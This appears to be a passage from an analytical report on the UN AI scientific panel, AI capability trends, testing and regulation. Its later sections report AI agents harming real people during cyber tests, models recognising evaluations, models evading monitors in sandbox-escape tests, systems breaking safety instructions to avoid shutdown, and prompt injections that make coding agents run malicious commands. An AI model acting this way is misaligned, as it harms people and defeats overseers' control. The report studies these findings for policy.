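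Institutions may still matter, although Denmark is an awkward example because its employers can dismiss workers fairly easily by European standards. Neither study is an experiment, and researchers can only partly separate the effects of AI from those of rising interest rates and technology companies' post-pandemic cutbacks in the same period. The panel also sensibly warns about "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate what their AI does. Some employers may blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

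The evidence is better for individual tasks. Randomised experiments have found that AI helps people do well-defined writing, coding and consulting work faster or better. The panel explains that these gains may take years to appear in national statistics because firms first have to spend money on data, training and new ways of working. Measured productivity can therefore stay flat or dip before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Similarly, electric motors reached factories decades before output clearly benefited, because owners had to redesign the factories around them.

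Forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy vary widely. The panel cites a low estimate of under 1% total productivity gain over ten years. Intermediate estimates put GDP 5% to 7% higher over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages collapse.

For a middle view, the panel cites a large survey of economists and other forecasters. It writes that their median estimate of AI's contribution to US productivity growth is about 1.2% a year by 2030, but its footnote gives 1.2% as the forecast for total productivity growth, only part of which would come from AI. If 1.2% is AI's contribution alone, the typical forecaster expects AI to add about 17 times as much as the low estimate, which works out at about 0.07% a year. If 1.2% is total growth, the figure doesn't show how much AI adds.

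### The jobs that did not exist in 1940

In its summary, the panel supports the idea that technology creates work by stating that "over 60% of jobs in 2018 compared to 1945 are new". In its chapter on the economy, it instead claims that roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The chapter cites *New Frontiers* (2024) by Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller, whose subtitle gives the period as 1940–2018.

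The chapter gives the correct year, but the summary is off by five years. That error hardly affects the argument, and neither does the change from "roughly" to "over". Leaving out the United States is more serious, because a study of American jobs doesn't show that 60% of work in Malawi or Bangladesh is new. Many delegates will have read only the summary, and many of them represent countries where most people work on small farms or in informal trade.

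"New" work also includes new specialisms within old occupations, because Autor and colleagues tracked job titles that the US Census Bureau had added to its lists. They also found that automation has eroded demand for labour more strongly since about 1980, without a matching increase in the effect of technologies that create new work. That finding is much less reassuring than the sentence in the summary. The figure also covers 78 years of change, so it can't be used to predict whether a 50-year-old translator will get one of the new jobs.

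### Who builds AI and who depends on it

In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, which are groups of linked chips for training and running models. China had 15% and the rest of the world 10%. The panel restates the US share under one of its charts as close to 75% of *global* AI computing capacity. That is a broader claim, because the 500 clusters exclude smaller ones and any that their owners keep secret. If Chinese owners disclose less than American ones, the US share will look too high.

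The panel also counts notable AI models, using figures from Stanford University's AI Index. US institutions produced 59 in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and all others 13. China made about a third of the models with 15% of the counted computing power, so computing power is an imperfect measure of who can build AI. Chinese developers may be more efficient, the count may miss some of their machines, or many notable models may not need a giant cluster.

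Private companies developed 91% of those models, so they make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release that the Holy See wanted ethics to inform. Further up the supply chain, ASML has at least 80% of the world market for the machines that print the most advanced chips, as TSMC does for making those chips and Nvidia for designing AI chips. These market shares are among the panel's firmer figures on concentration, but its warning that such concentration could lead to authoritarian rule is mostly argument. Two of its references for the warning are *Technofeudalism*, by the former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis, and an article called "Technofascism" by the panel member Mark Coeckelbergh.

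Most countries therefore use AI that others have built. The panel argues that the AI divide is about more than access, because a country that relies on foreign models and data centres may have little control over their standards or how well they suit local needs. Language is the clearest example, since people speak more than 7,000 languages and developers train and test models on only a small fraction of them. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has mistranslated smallpox as syphilis and intravenous antibiotics as intravenous insecticides.

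Models that anyone can download offer a partial remedy. A country can adapt them to its own languages, keep sensitive data within its borders and go on using them if the developer stops offering them. But anyone can also remove their safeguards, and the developer can't see who has.

Finally, citing a 2025 report by the UN's trade and development agency, the panel writes that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, are not engaged in major discussions about governing AI. The figure originated in *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report that proposed the panel. That report counted membership of seven initiatives outside the UN, such as those of the G7 and the OECD. The figure is a fair measure of exclusion from groups of mostly rich countries, but it gives little indication of how engaged those 118 governments are now that all of them can attend the Global Dialogue.

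### Kinds of evidence and the gaps that remain

Unlike the IPCC, which uses standard terms for confidence, the panel does not grade its findings by the strength of the evidence. Sorting the main findings by type shows how much they differ.

| Type of evidence | Findings | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiments | AI tutors in Türkiye, political persuasion, gains on writing and coding tasks | Short periods and artificial settings |
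| Observation | Employment in the United States and Denmark, accuracy of eye screening in India | Other causes are hard to rule out |
| Estimates from surveys | 1.2 million children in sexualised deepfakes | Depends on what people know and will report |
| Counts | Computing clusters, notable models, the 118 countries | Depends on what counts and what is public |
| Testimony and lawsuits | Deaths after conversations with chatbots | Shows cases, not rates or proven causes |
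| Company figures and trade press | Over a billion weekly users of conversational AI, 93% accuracy in triage | The source has an interest in the result |
| Economic models and forecasts | Effects on GDP, productivity and wages | Depends on assumptions about adoption |

The figure of a billion users is probably sound, because several companies each report hundreds of millions. But as the panel admits, no provider publishes a comparable total across platforms, and adding up the companies' numbers would double-count the many people who use more than one chatbot.

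The panel lists seven evidence gaps, beginning with the economy. It doesn't know whether gains on single tasks will add up to growth across an economy, or how AI will affect jobs. Most of the research comes from rich countries, large firms and formal employment, so it may not apply where most of the world's workers live. The panel also lacks standard measurements of AI's use of energy, water and minerals, and wants more research on the supply chain, from mines to the people who label training data.

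These admissions are useful, but the panel does not always keep to them. It writes that AI-made falsehoods and fake public agreement "corrode the shared reality" that democracy needs, yet in its list of gaps it says the path from individual conversations with AI to such effects on society "remains poorly understood". The evidence fits the second statement better, because researchers have measured a chatbot's effect on one person's opinion in one conversation, but nobody has yet followed the same people through years of daily use. That would require data that only the AI companies hold. The panel suggests that they share it with national statistical offices in a form that protects users' privacy.

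## Whether AI is outpacing the rules and the evidence

Formica's main empirical claim on 19 June was that the gap between technology and its safeguards is widening. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI agreed twelve days later, writing that AI capabilities are "advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them". The panel had many figures on what AI can do, fewer on how well anyone can test it, and almost none on the rules, so showing that the gap is wide is much easier than showing that it is growing.

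### Scores on benchmarks

The panel's simplest measure of pace is the best score that any model has reached on a benchmark.

| Benchmark | Subject | Earlier best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions for general-purpose AI | 8% | 45%, 16 months later |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | 36% in 2023 | About 95% in 2026 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematical reasoning | 19% in January 2025 | 88% in 2026 |

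These scores show that models improved a great deal, but not how fast. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so progress has to look slower near the top. A rise from 8% to 45% is therefore not necessarily a bigger gain in ability than one from 45% to 60%.

The research group Epoch AI tries to avoid this problem by combining about 40 benchmarks into a single index. The panel's chart of the index shows the best score rising by 8.1 points a year until April 2024 and 15.3 points a year since. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

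The best model scored about 154 in November 2025. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by autumn 2026. A gain of about 12 points in roughly a year suggests that progress on this index stayed fast but did not speed up again.

### What a time horizon measures

The panel's other main measure comes from METR, the non-profit group that tests models. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and times them. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time:

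$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is how long the task takes a human expert, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon $h$ is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. It measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

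According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but only about 70 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.6, so the curve predicts that the model would complete a 40-hour task about a third of the time. The 12-hour figure would badly mislead an employer who needs work to be right nearly every time.

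The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. One of the measure's main authors wrote in an account of its limits (METR, 2026) that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so a 12-hour task is closer to what a new contractor could do in that time than to what an experienced employee could.

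The estimates for single models are very rough. Understanding AI reported that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, and quoted METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". METR had too few long tasks left that the best models could not do, and by May 2026 it was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more, and METR (2026) lowered some recent results by up to 20% after it fixed a modelling mistake.

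The trend is more reliable than any single point on it. It covers tasks that take from seconds to many hours, so a twofold error in one model's horizon barely changes the slope. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The panel's chart shows a doubling time of 6.6 months until October 2024 and 4.6 months since.

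The evidence that the trend has accelerated is weaker than the evidence for the trend itself. METR has estimated, rather than measured, how long people take to complete most of its longest tasks. If these estimates are systematically too high, they overstate both the abilities of the best recent models and the acceleration.

### Ten months of doubling

The panel published its report in July 2026, and the next Global Dialogue meets ten months later, in May 2027. If the time horizon doubles every $d$ months, it grows by a factor of $2^{10/d}$ over that period. The table starts from 16 hours, the longest horizon that METR considered reliable at the time, and includes a doubling time of 3.6 months, which appeared in reports on METR's November 2026 update.

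| Doubling time | Growth over ten months | A 16-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6 months | 2.9 times | 46 hours |
| 4.6 months | 4.5 times | 72 hours |
| 3.6 months | 6.9 times | 110 hours |

If these trends continue, the agents that delegates discuss in New York will succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person just over one working week on the slowest trend, or nearly three weeks on the fastest. Either way, the evidence in the July report will be out of date by then, and the evidence in the first annual report will be out of date soon after it appears.

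This is an extrapolation and could be wrong in either direction. Developers might run short of energy, data or money, or AI might speed up its own development. But early signs suggest the trend has held. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR had to add much longer tasks to its tests to measure this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who reported on that update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also wrote in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

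### Mathematics and judgement

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: Epoch's own index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks. All three lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check whether an answer is right, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of problems and automatically reward correct answers. The fourth measure, which gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration.

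Mathematics is one field where AI has outpaced the panel's evidence. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). He released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it (2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with further computer checks (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, when the previous record for a whole year was four. Five months before the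 Riemann proof, the panel was measuring progress with a benchmark of questions that people could already answer.

Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of employees, including the two with the highest scores on its index, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

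Formica's claim of a widening gap is strongest in software, mathematics and cybersecurity, where AI is moving fastest. It is weaker for models that advise judges or social workers, whose work depends more on good judgement. But AI can still do harm in those jobs, because an employer may use a model before its judgement is good enough.

### Why testing falls behind

The panel writes that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see the results companies choose to share. Some leading developers hold back models they consider too risky, but they set the thresholds themselves and no outsider verifies them.

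Inviting outside assessors solves only part of this problem. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026 and found that progress there might have doubled. But the published assessment was heavily redacted, and according to Globaia, METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores no longer show which is better. Models may have seen the answers during training, so researchers increasingly keep their questions private. Replacing an old test with a realistic task is expensive because someone has to build a working environment and pay experts to spend days in it.

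A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. This makes good behaviour in the test less reassuring, although it does not show that the model behaved better because it considered that possibility.

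AI agents can also be dangerous to test. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI had given them internet access to mimic an attacker's tools. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and redesigned some of them, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Most testing resumed around the end of September. A government with one of the world's best-equipped testing bodies therefore lost several weeks of its most important cyber testing.

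### Monitoring after release

If tests before release are unreliable, developers can monitor agents in use, usually by having one AI model review another's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls a system monitorable to the extent that people can tell from such evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

In July the panel called reading a model's written reasoning a promising way to look for hidden dangerous behaviour, provided the reasoning is faithful and people can read it. AISI had warned in May that this kind of oversight might erode. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening in new models, some faster than they had expected.

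UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their reasoning reveals. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain them), recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

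The results show that the models can do this when instructed, but not whether they would do it otherwise. The results are still among the best evidence for Formica's claim, because AISI tracked the same properties over several months and many of them got worse.

### Cyber security and loss of control

The panel treats cybersecurity as its main example of an ability that can help or harm. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Defenders can patch such flaws, but an attacker who finds them first can exploit them.

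Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after it began using these models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The panel calls this a 1,000% surge, which understates the 14- to 21-fold increase. The fixes helped Firefox users, though the bugs had been there all along. A small hospital that runs old software has no comparable team to fix its bugs.

By December, AI models had become even better at attacking computer networks. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, and before April no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network. The models had their safeguards off, faced no active defenders and started with extra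 access because of a setup error, so a real attack on a well-run company would be harder. But GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for breaking in was $168, so an attacker could afford many failed attempts.

Agents can also be attacked. The panel cites tests in which attackers hid instructions in documents or code and got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

The panel's evidence on loss of control is less direct. The panel says that AI systems have broken safety instructions in laboratories to avoid being shut down, and that nobody has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. A laboratory scenario can push a model towards behaviour that it would rarely show in ordinary use. In AISI's August incident, the agents affected real people, but the incident was limited because AISI could stop its tests. The laboratory findings and the incident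 both make it harder to assume that an agent will stay within its instructions, but neither shows that AI systems are about to escape human control.

The panel adds that AI is increasingly used to do AI research. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, AI agents outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but were less successful on eight-hour tasks. The panel warns that models have improved since then. It also reports that AI developers use AI to write 75% of their new code. If this speeds up the next generation of models, the people who test and regulate them will have even less time to do so.

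### The rules at the end of 2026

The panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to company codes, and found that most are at company level and few measure their own effectiveness. In October, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) stated that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk. AISI wants to help develop better ones but does not seek to make them compulsory.

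The European Union has the most extensive binding law. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Bans on a few uses began in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies need to comply with the rules were not ready.

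The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported the first deadlines, which six companies have agreed to meet.

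Members of Congress have also put forward three major proposals, which Transformer (2026) compares in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law, in force since August 2024 | High-risk rules in December 2027 and August 2028 under the Commission's proposal |
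| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December, minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposal in Congress | Would set no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal in Congress | Would require approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most measures would take 18 months to start |

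The Accord set its first deadline only three months after the signing, which shows that governments and companies can move quickly. It was quick partly because nobody had to pass a law, so a company that misses the deadline breaks a promise but does nothing illegal. The proposals in Congress are stronger as written, but none has legal force until lawmakers pass it.

### Wide or widening

The delay between a new AI ability and a rule that covers it can be measured roughly, although rules have no unit that would allow a direct comparison with capabilities. Suppose this delay is always two years. Time horizons would grow about 12-fold during the delay if they doubled every 6.6 months, and about 37-fold if they doubled every 4.6 months. The faster doubling would therefore triple the gap even if lawmakers were no slower than before.

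This is the best argument that the gap is widening, but it assumes that the acceleration is real and that the delay hasn't shrunk enough to offset it. The evidence for the acceleration comes mostly from programming and mathematics. At a doubling time of 4.6 months, lawmakers would have to cut a two-year delay to less than 17 months to stop the gap from growing. The EU was lengthening the delay for high-risk systems, and the United States has been faster only with voluntary commitments.

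The evidence on oversight is more direct. AISI found that frontier models became harder to monitor during 2026, and METR ran out of tasks long enough to test the best ones. The gap between what frontier models can do and what people can test or monitor therefore probably widened that year. It is much less certain that AI rules in general fell further behind. The panel's list of instruments covers a single point in time, so it can't show a trend, and the panel admits that it has little evidence on whether existing rules work.

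Formica's wording was therefore reasonable but broader than the evidence. He spoke of "technology" in general, but few of these measurements apply to the ordinary software that sorts benefit claims or sets insurance prices. Some of that software has changed little in years, so rules can catch up with it.

### Acting too early or too late

Even if AI is outpacing the rules and the evidence, that alone is not a reason for governments to hurry, because they face what the panel calls an evidence dilemma. They must either act now on weak evidence or wait for better evidence that may come too late. They risk restricting something that would never have caused harm, or waiting for proof of a danger that turns out to be real. In June, South Korea had stressed the first risk, warning against rules based on fear, and France the second, warning against staying quiet.

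A simple calculation shows how the stakes should affect the choice. Let $p$ be the probability that the danger is real, $D$ the harm that acting now would prevent if it is, and $C$ the cost of acting. Acting now is worth it when

$$p \times D > C$$

Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and would prevent $25 billion of harm if the danger is real. A government should then act if it thinks the chance of danger is above 4%, which is far less certainty than a scientist would want before publishing a finding. If people could repair four-fifths of the harm afterwards, acting early would save only $5 billion, so the chance would have to be above 20%. If instead the government could drop the rule after a few months, having spent only a quarter of the cost, the original threshold would fall to 1%.

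These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable figures for the dangers of advanced AI. But the calculation shows why different risks need different standards of proof. A company can withdraw a chatbot that gives poor tax advice and compensate its customers, but it can't recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it, so weaker evidence should be enough to delay that model's release. The calculation also supports temporary rules with a fixed review date, since they do less harm if they turn out to be mistaken.

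At the report's launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). In *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, Kawamori quotes Ressa as saying that the harm from waiting was growing. That may be true of frontier models, but neither remark helps a government decide which rule to adopt, and a bad rule also does harm.

### The case for resilience

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, makes one of the strongest cases against drastic early action. They accept that AI will matter as much as electricity, but expect its effects to arrive over decades. A new ability has little effect until companies build products around it and people change how they work. In areas such as medicine, existing rules and fear of liability slow adoption further. They conclude that society has more time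 to adapt than benchmark scores suggest.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restrictions can create the dangers they are meant to prevent. If governments try to limit powerful AI to a few companies, those companies gain more power, and a failure at one of them affects everyone. Fewer outsiders can study the models or build defences. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and mistakes, whatever their source. In cyber security, for example, they would help defenders use AI to find flaws before attackers do.

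Firefox's 423 fixes are a good example of what they have in mind. The poor results on judgement also support their view that success on a benchmark does not transfer directly to ordinary work. (Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised by METR's results, according to Newsroom America.)

But slow adoption offers much less protection against misuse. A hospital may take ten years to reorganise its work around AI, while a criminal needs only access to a model and a target. No institution had to change before models could break into AISI's network. Defenders need time to test a patch and install it on every machine, and many of the organisations most at risk have few staff to do this. Resilience also takes time to build, so a government that relies on it has to start before the attacks come.

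The argument does not apply to every early action, either. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to reduce uncertainty by funding research, requiring more transparency and tracking incidents. These measures are a small burden compared with a ban, and governments can repeal them if the danger does not appear. They would also produce evidence sooner by giving outside researchers information that only the companies now have. The harder disagreement is over whether governments should be able to block a model's release, as all three proposals in Congress would allow. A government that wrongly lets a developer publish a model for download cannot reverse that decision, whereas it can easily lift a temporary block on a model that stays on the developer's servers.

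## The Geneva meeting and what the Holy See asked for afterwards

António Guterres released the panel's report in New York on 1 July, five days before governments met to discuss it. In his prepared remarks, published in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he called the report a "downpayment" on the panel's promise to separate "science from slop". He told governments "Do not wait", arguing that they and their citizens lose influence over where AI leads for as long as it develops without common rules.

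Guterres was talking about influence, whereas the evidence dilemma concerns harm that may or may not turn out to be real. His point would hold even if AI proved fairly safe, because a few companies and countries would have settled the important questions in the meantime. His argument is also political, and the panel's rules would not have let the panel make it. He handed over to the co-chairs to present the findings, "in full respect for the Panel's independence".

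### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue opened on 6 July at Palexpo, an exhibition centre in Geneva. Guterres spoke of 193 nations taking part, but at least 30 UN members sent no delegation. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, delegations came from 163 countries, with over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants in all. (Officials had given higher figures on the day, including more than 4,000 registrations.)

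The General Assembly had prescribed seven subjects, which the Dialogue's co-chairs compressed into four themes:

- the opportunities of AI and its social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- the AI divide
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- human rights and human oversight.

Each theme had its own discussion, and ministers and ambassadors spoke in separate sessions. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the opening, records the rules for those sessions. Each country had three minutes, and heads of government and groups of countries had five, after which the microphone switched off automatically. Uruguay's speech for the Group of 77 and China breaks off in the middle of a sentence about the panel.

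Speeches like these put a government's position on record but leave no room for bargaining, and the co-chairs did not expect any. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, who chaired the meeting with Egriselda López of El Salvador, said the aim was to understand differences better, not to eliminate them.

### What the panel told governments

Bengio and Ressa presented the report with a speaker from each of the seven working groups. Bengio repeated that it made no specific policy recommendations. He then warned that commercial and geopolitical interests were largely setting the direction and speed of AI without proper guardrails, and called this path "seriously dangerous". He introduced the warning with "in my opinion", which distinguished it from the panel's findings. But one of the co-chairs closed the session by saying "Please act", without marking this as a personal opinion.

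Ressa cited three cases from the report: the medical mistranslations in Tigrinya, the 27-year-old software flaw an AI model found, and the 14-year-old boy who died after months of conversation with a chatbot. She added that the boy's case had ended in a settlement this year, so no court will decide what part the chatbot played. She told ministers that most countries cannot yet test or audit these systems on their own terms, and that they should not "wait for certainty that will not arrive in time to matter".

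Some working-group speakers came closer to giving advice. Balaraman Ravindran called for "rapid coordinated international standards". Rita Orji said that taking down false posts is not enough, and that governance must also cover how systems select their targets, amplify content and reward engagement over accuracy. Her reasoning resembles what Formica told the Assembly in June, since both trace harm to design decisions.

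Two of the presentations are also relevant to the panel's independence. Joëlle Barral, who works at Google DeepMind, used AlphaFold as a main example of AI's benefits to science without mentioning that her employer had built it. AlphaFold is an obvious choice, having predicted the structures of over 200 million proteins, but she could easily have disclosed the connection. Song Haitao, who presented the findings on governance in Chinese, said that China had been able to empower developing countries through its cooperation with the UN. The English text came through an interpreter and transcription software, so the phrasing may be inaccurate. Even so, praise for a member's own government seems out of place in a presentation of findings by experts who serve in a personal capacity.

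### Where governments agreed and split

Nearly every government that spoke at the opening wanted AI to serve people, and most wanted more help for countries with little infrastructure, but they differed over what should come first. Organisations and governments sent over 1,500 written submissions during six months of consultations before the meeting. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) found in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

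The two priorities overlap more than the rankings suggest. Lesotho's deputy prime minister told the meeting that countries without skills and institutions cannot regulate AI effectively. A health ministry with no trained staff cannot check whether a diagnostic tool is safe for its patients, so building its capacity is also a safety measure. The choice becomes harder when money is short, because a new data centre and a testing laboratory compete for the same budget.

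The Group of 77 called AI "first and foremost a development issue". Zambia spoke for the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, which it founded with China in 2024. The Group of Friends wanted the UN to play the central role in development cooperation, and every country to choose its own path for AI. It also urged states not to take "unilateral economic measures" that break international law, probably a reference to US controls on chip exports.

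A few leaders asked for binding rules. Eswatini's prime minister said voluntary principles were important but "not enough", and wanted rules that can be audited and remedies people can use. Georgia's president called for a robust international legal framework. Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, was ready for "binding international rules" wherever voluntary principles fall short, although his example was military AI, which is outside the Dialogue's mandate. El Salvador's vice-president put more weight on innovation and said the challenge was not to slow technological progress.

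Frieden also described AI as "value neutral", the opposite of what Formica had told the Assembly. Yet Frieden asked for binding rules, which Formica had not done.

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science and technology office. According to Tanner and colleagues, she emphasised adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. An adviser is a modest choice for a meeting that over 60 ministers attended, but the United States could also have stayed away, since in September 2025 it had strongly opposed every multilateral initiative on AI governance, as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* explains.

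China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke about the AI divide, according to *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). At a conference in Shanghai later in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. On 23 July, Tanner and colleagues held a private discussion of the summer's meetings. Speakers noted that the organisation had no Western participants and few African ones, and thought it offered more show than clear commitments.

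Tanner and colleagues report that Roberto Viola of the European Commission, speaking for the European Union, asked for shared scientific evidence that governments could trust as independent and warned governments against competing to weaken their rules. The EU had itself just finalised a 16-month delay to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

### What the meeting produced

On the first day, an AFP reporter asked whether the meeting would end with a joint statement. López pointed instead to a summary that she and Tammsaar would write, and to the AI Partnership Hub, a voluntary platform where governments and others list projects under way. The United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* records the exchange.

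The co-chairs' summary identifies four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI holds promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access
- large gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them takes sustained investment and cooperation
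- respect for human rights, and especially the protection of children, matters throughout the life of an AI system
- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to work together.

Probably no delegation would object to any of these points. None of them mentions binding rules or the testing of frontier models, although safety was one of the four themes and the first priority of most groups outside government. The co-chairs may have left both out because governments had not agreed on them. Two ambassadors wrote the summary, so it does not commit any other government.

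Guterres had asked for much more in his opening speech. He wanted common baselines for frontier systems, shared methods for evaluating their risks, and human decisions in high-stakes matters such as policing and health care. He proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge with three rules for companies:

- test any system that children can use for child safety, under independent oversight
- never let AI generate sexual images of children, and detect, report and remove such images
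- connect a child in distress to real human support.

Guterres also called on AI companies to disclose their use of carbon, water and land and to run every data centre on renewable energy by 2030. Neither appeal is legally binding. His planned Global Fund for AI would pay for skills, data and computing power in poorer countries. Baerbock told reporters that the fund would be in place before the next Dialogue, but couldn't say how large it would be. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to raise the money.

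On the second day, UN agencies launched an expanded UN AI Resource Hub, an online list of over 1,000 AI projects across the UN system. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, speakers said that only 87 of the 623 initiatives in the UN's capacity-building work involved more than one UN body. That is about one in seven, which fits Oweke's observation that UN agencies compete for mandates and money.

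Baerbock gave reporters an example from outside the Dialogue of a rule that had worked. People were using the chatbot Grok to make photographs of women and girls appear undressed. She said India would not allow the app in its market with this feature, and the feature soon disappeared. She concluded that governments do not have to wait for all 193 member states to agree. Acting alone can work for India, which has more than a billion people, but a company could leave Eswatini's market of little over a million with almost no loss. This helps explain why Eswatini's prime minister wanted rules that reach across borders.

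### New York in May 2027

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. On 16 October the Assembly's president appointed ambassadors Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea to chair it. They have a harder job than their predecessors, because governments are supposed to reach common understandings this time. López said the Geneva summary and the panel's work would be the starting point.

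The UN's page for the New York meeting lists the panel's next annual report as the meeting's scientific input but does not mention the three thematic briefs the panel had planned for the months in between.

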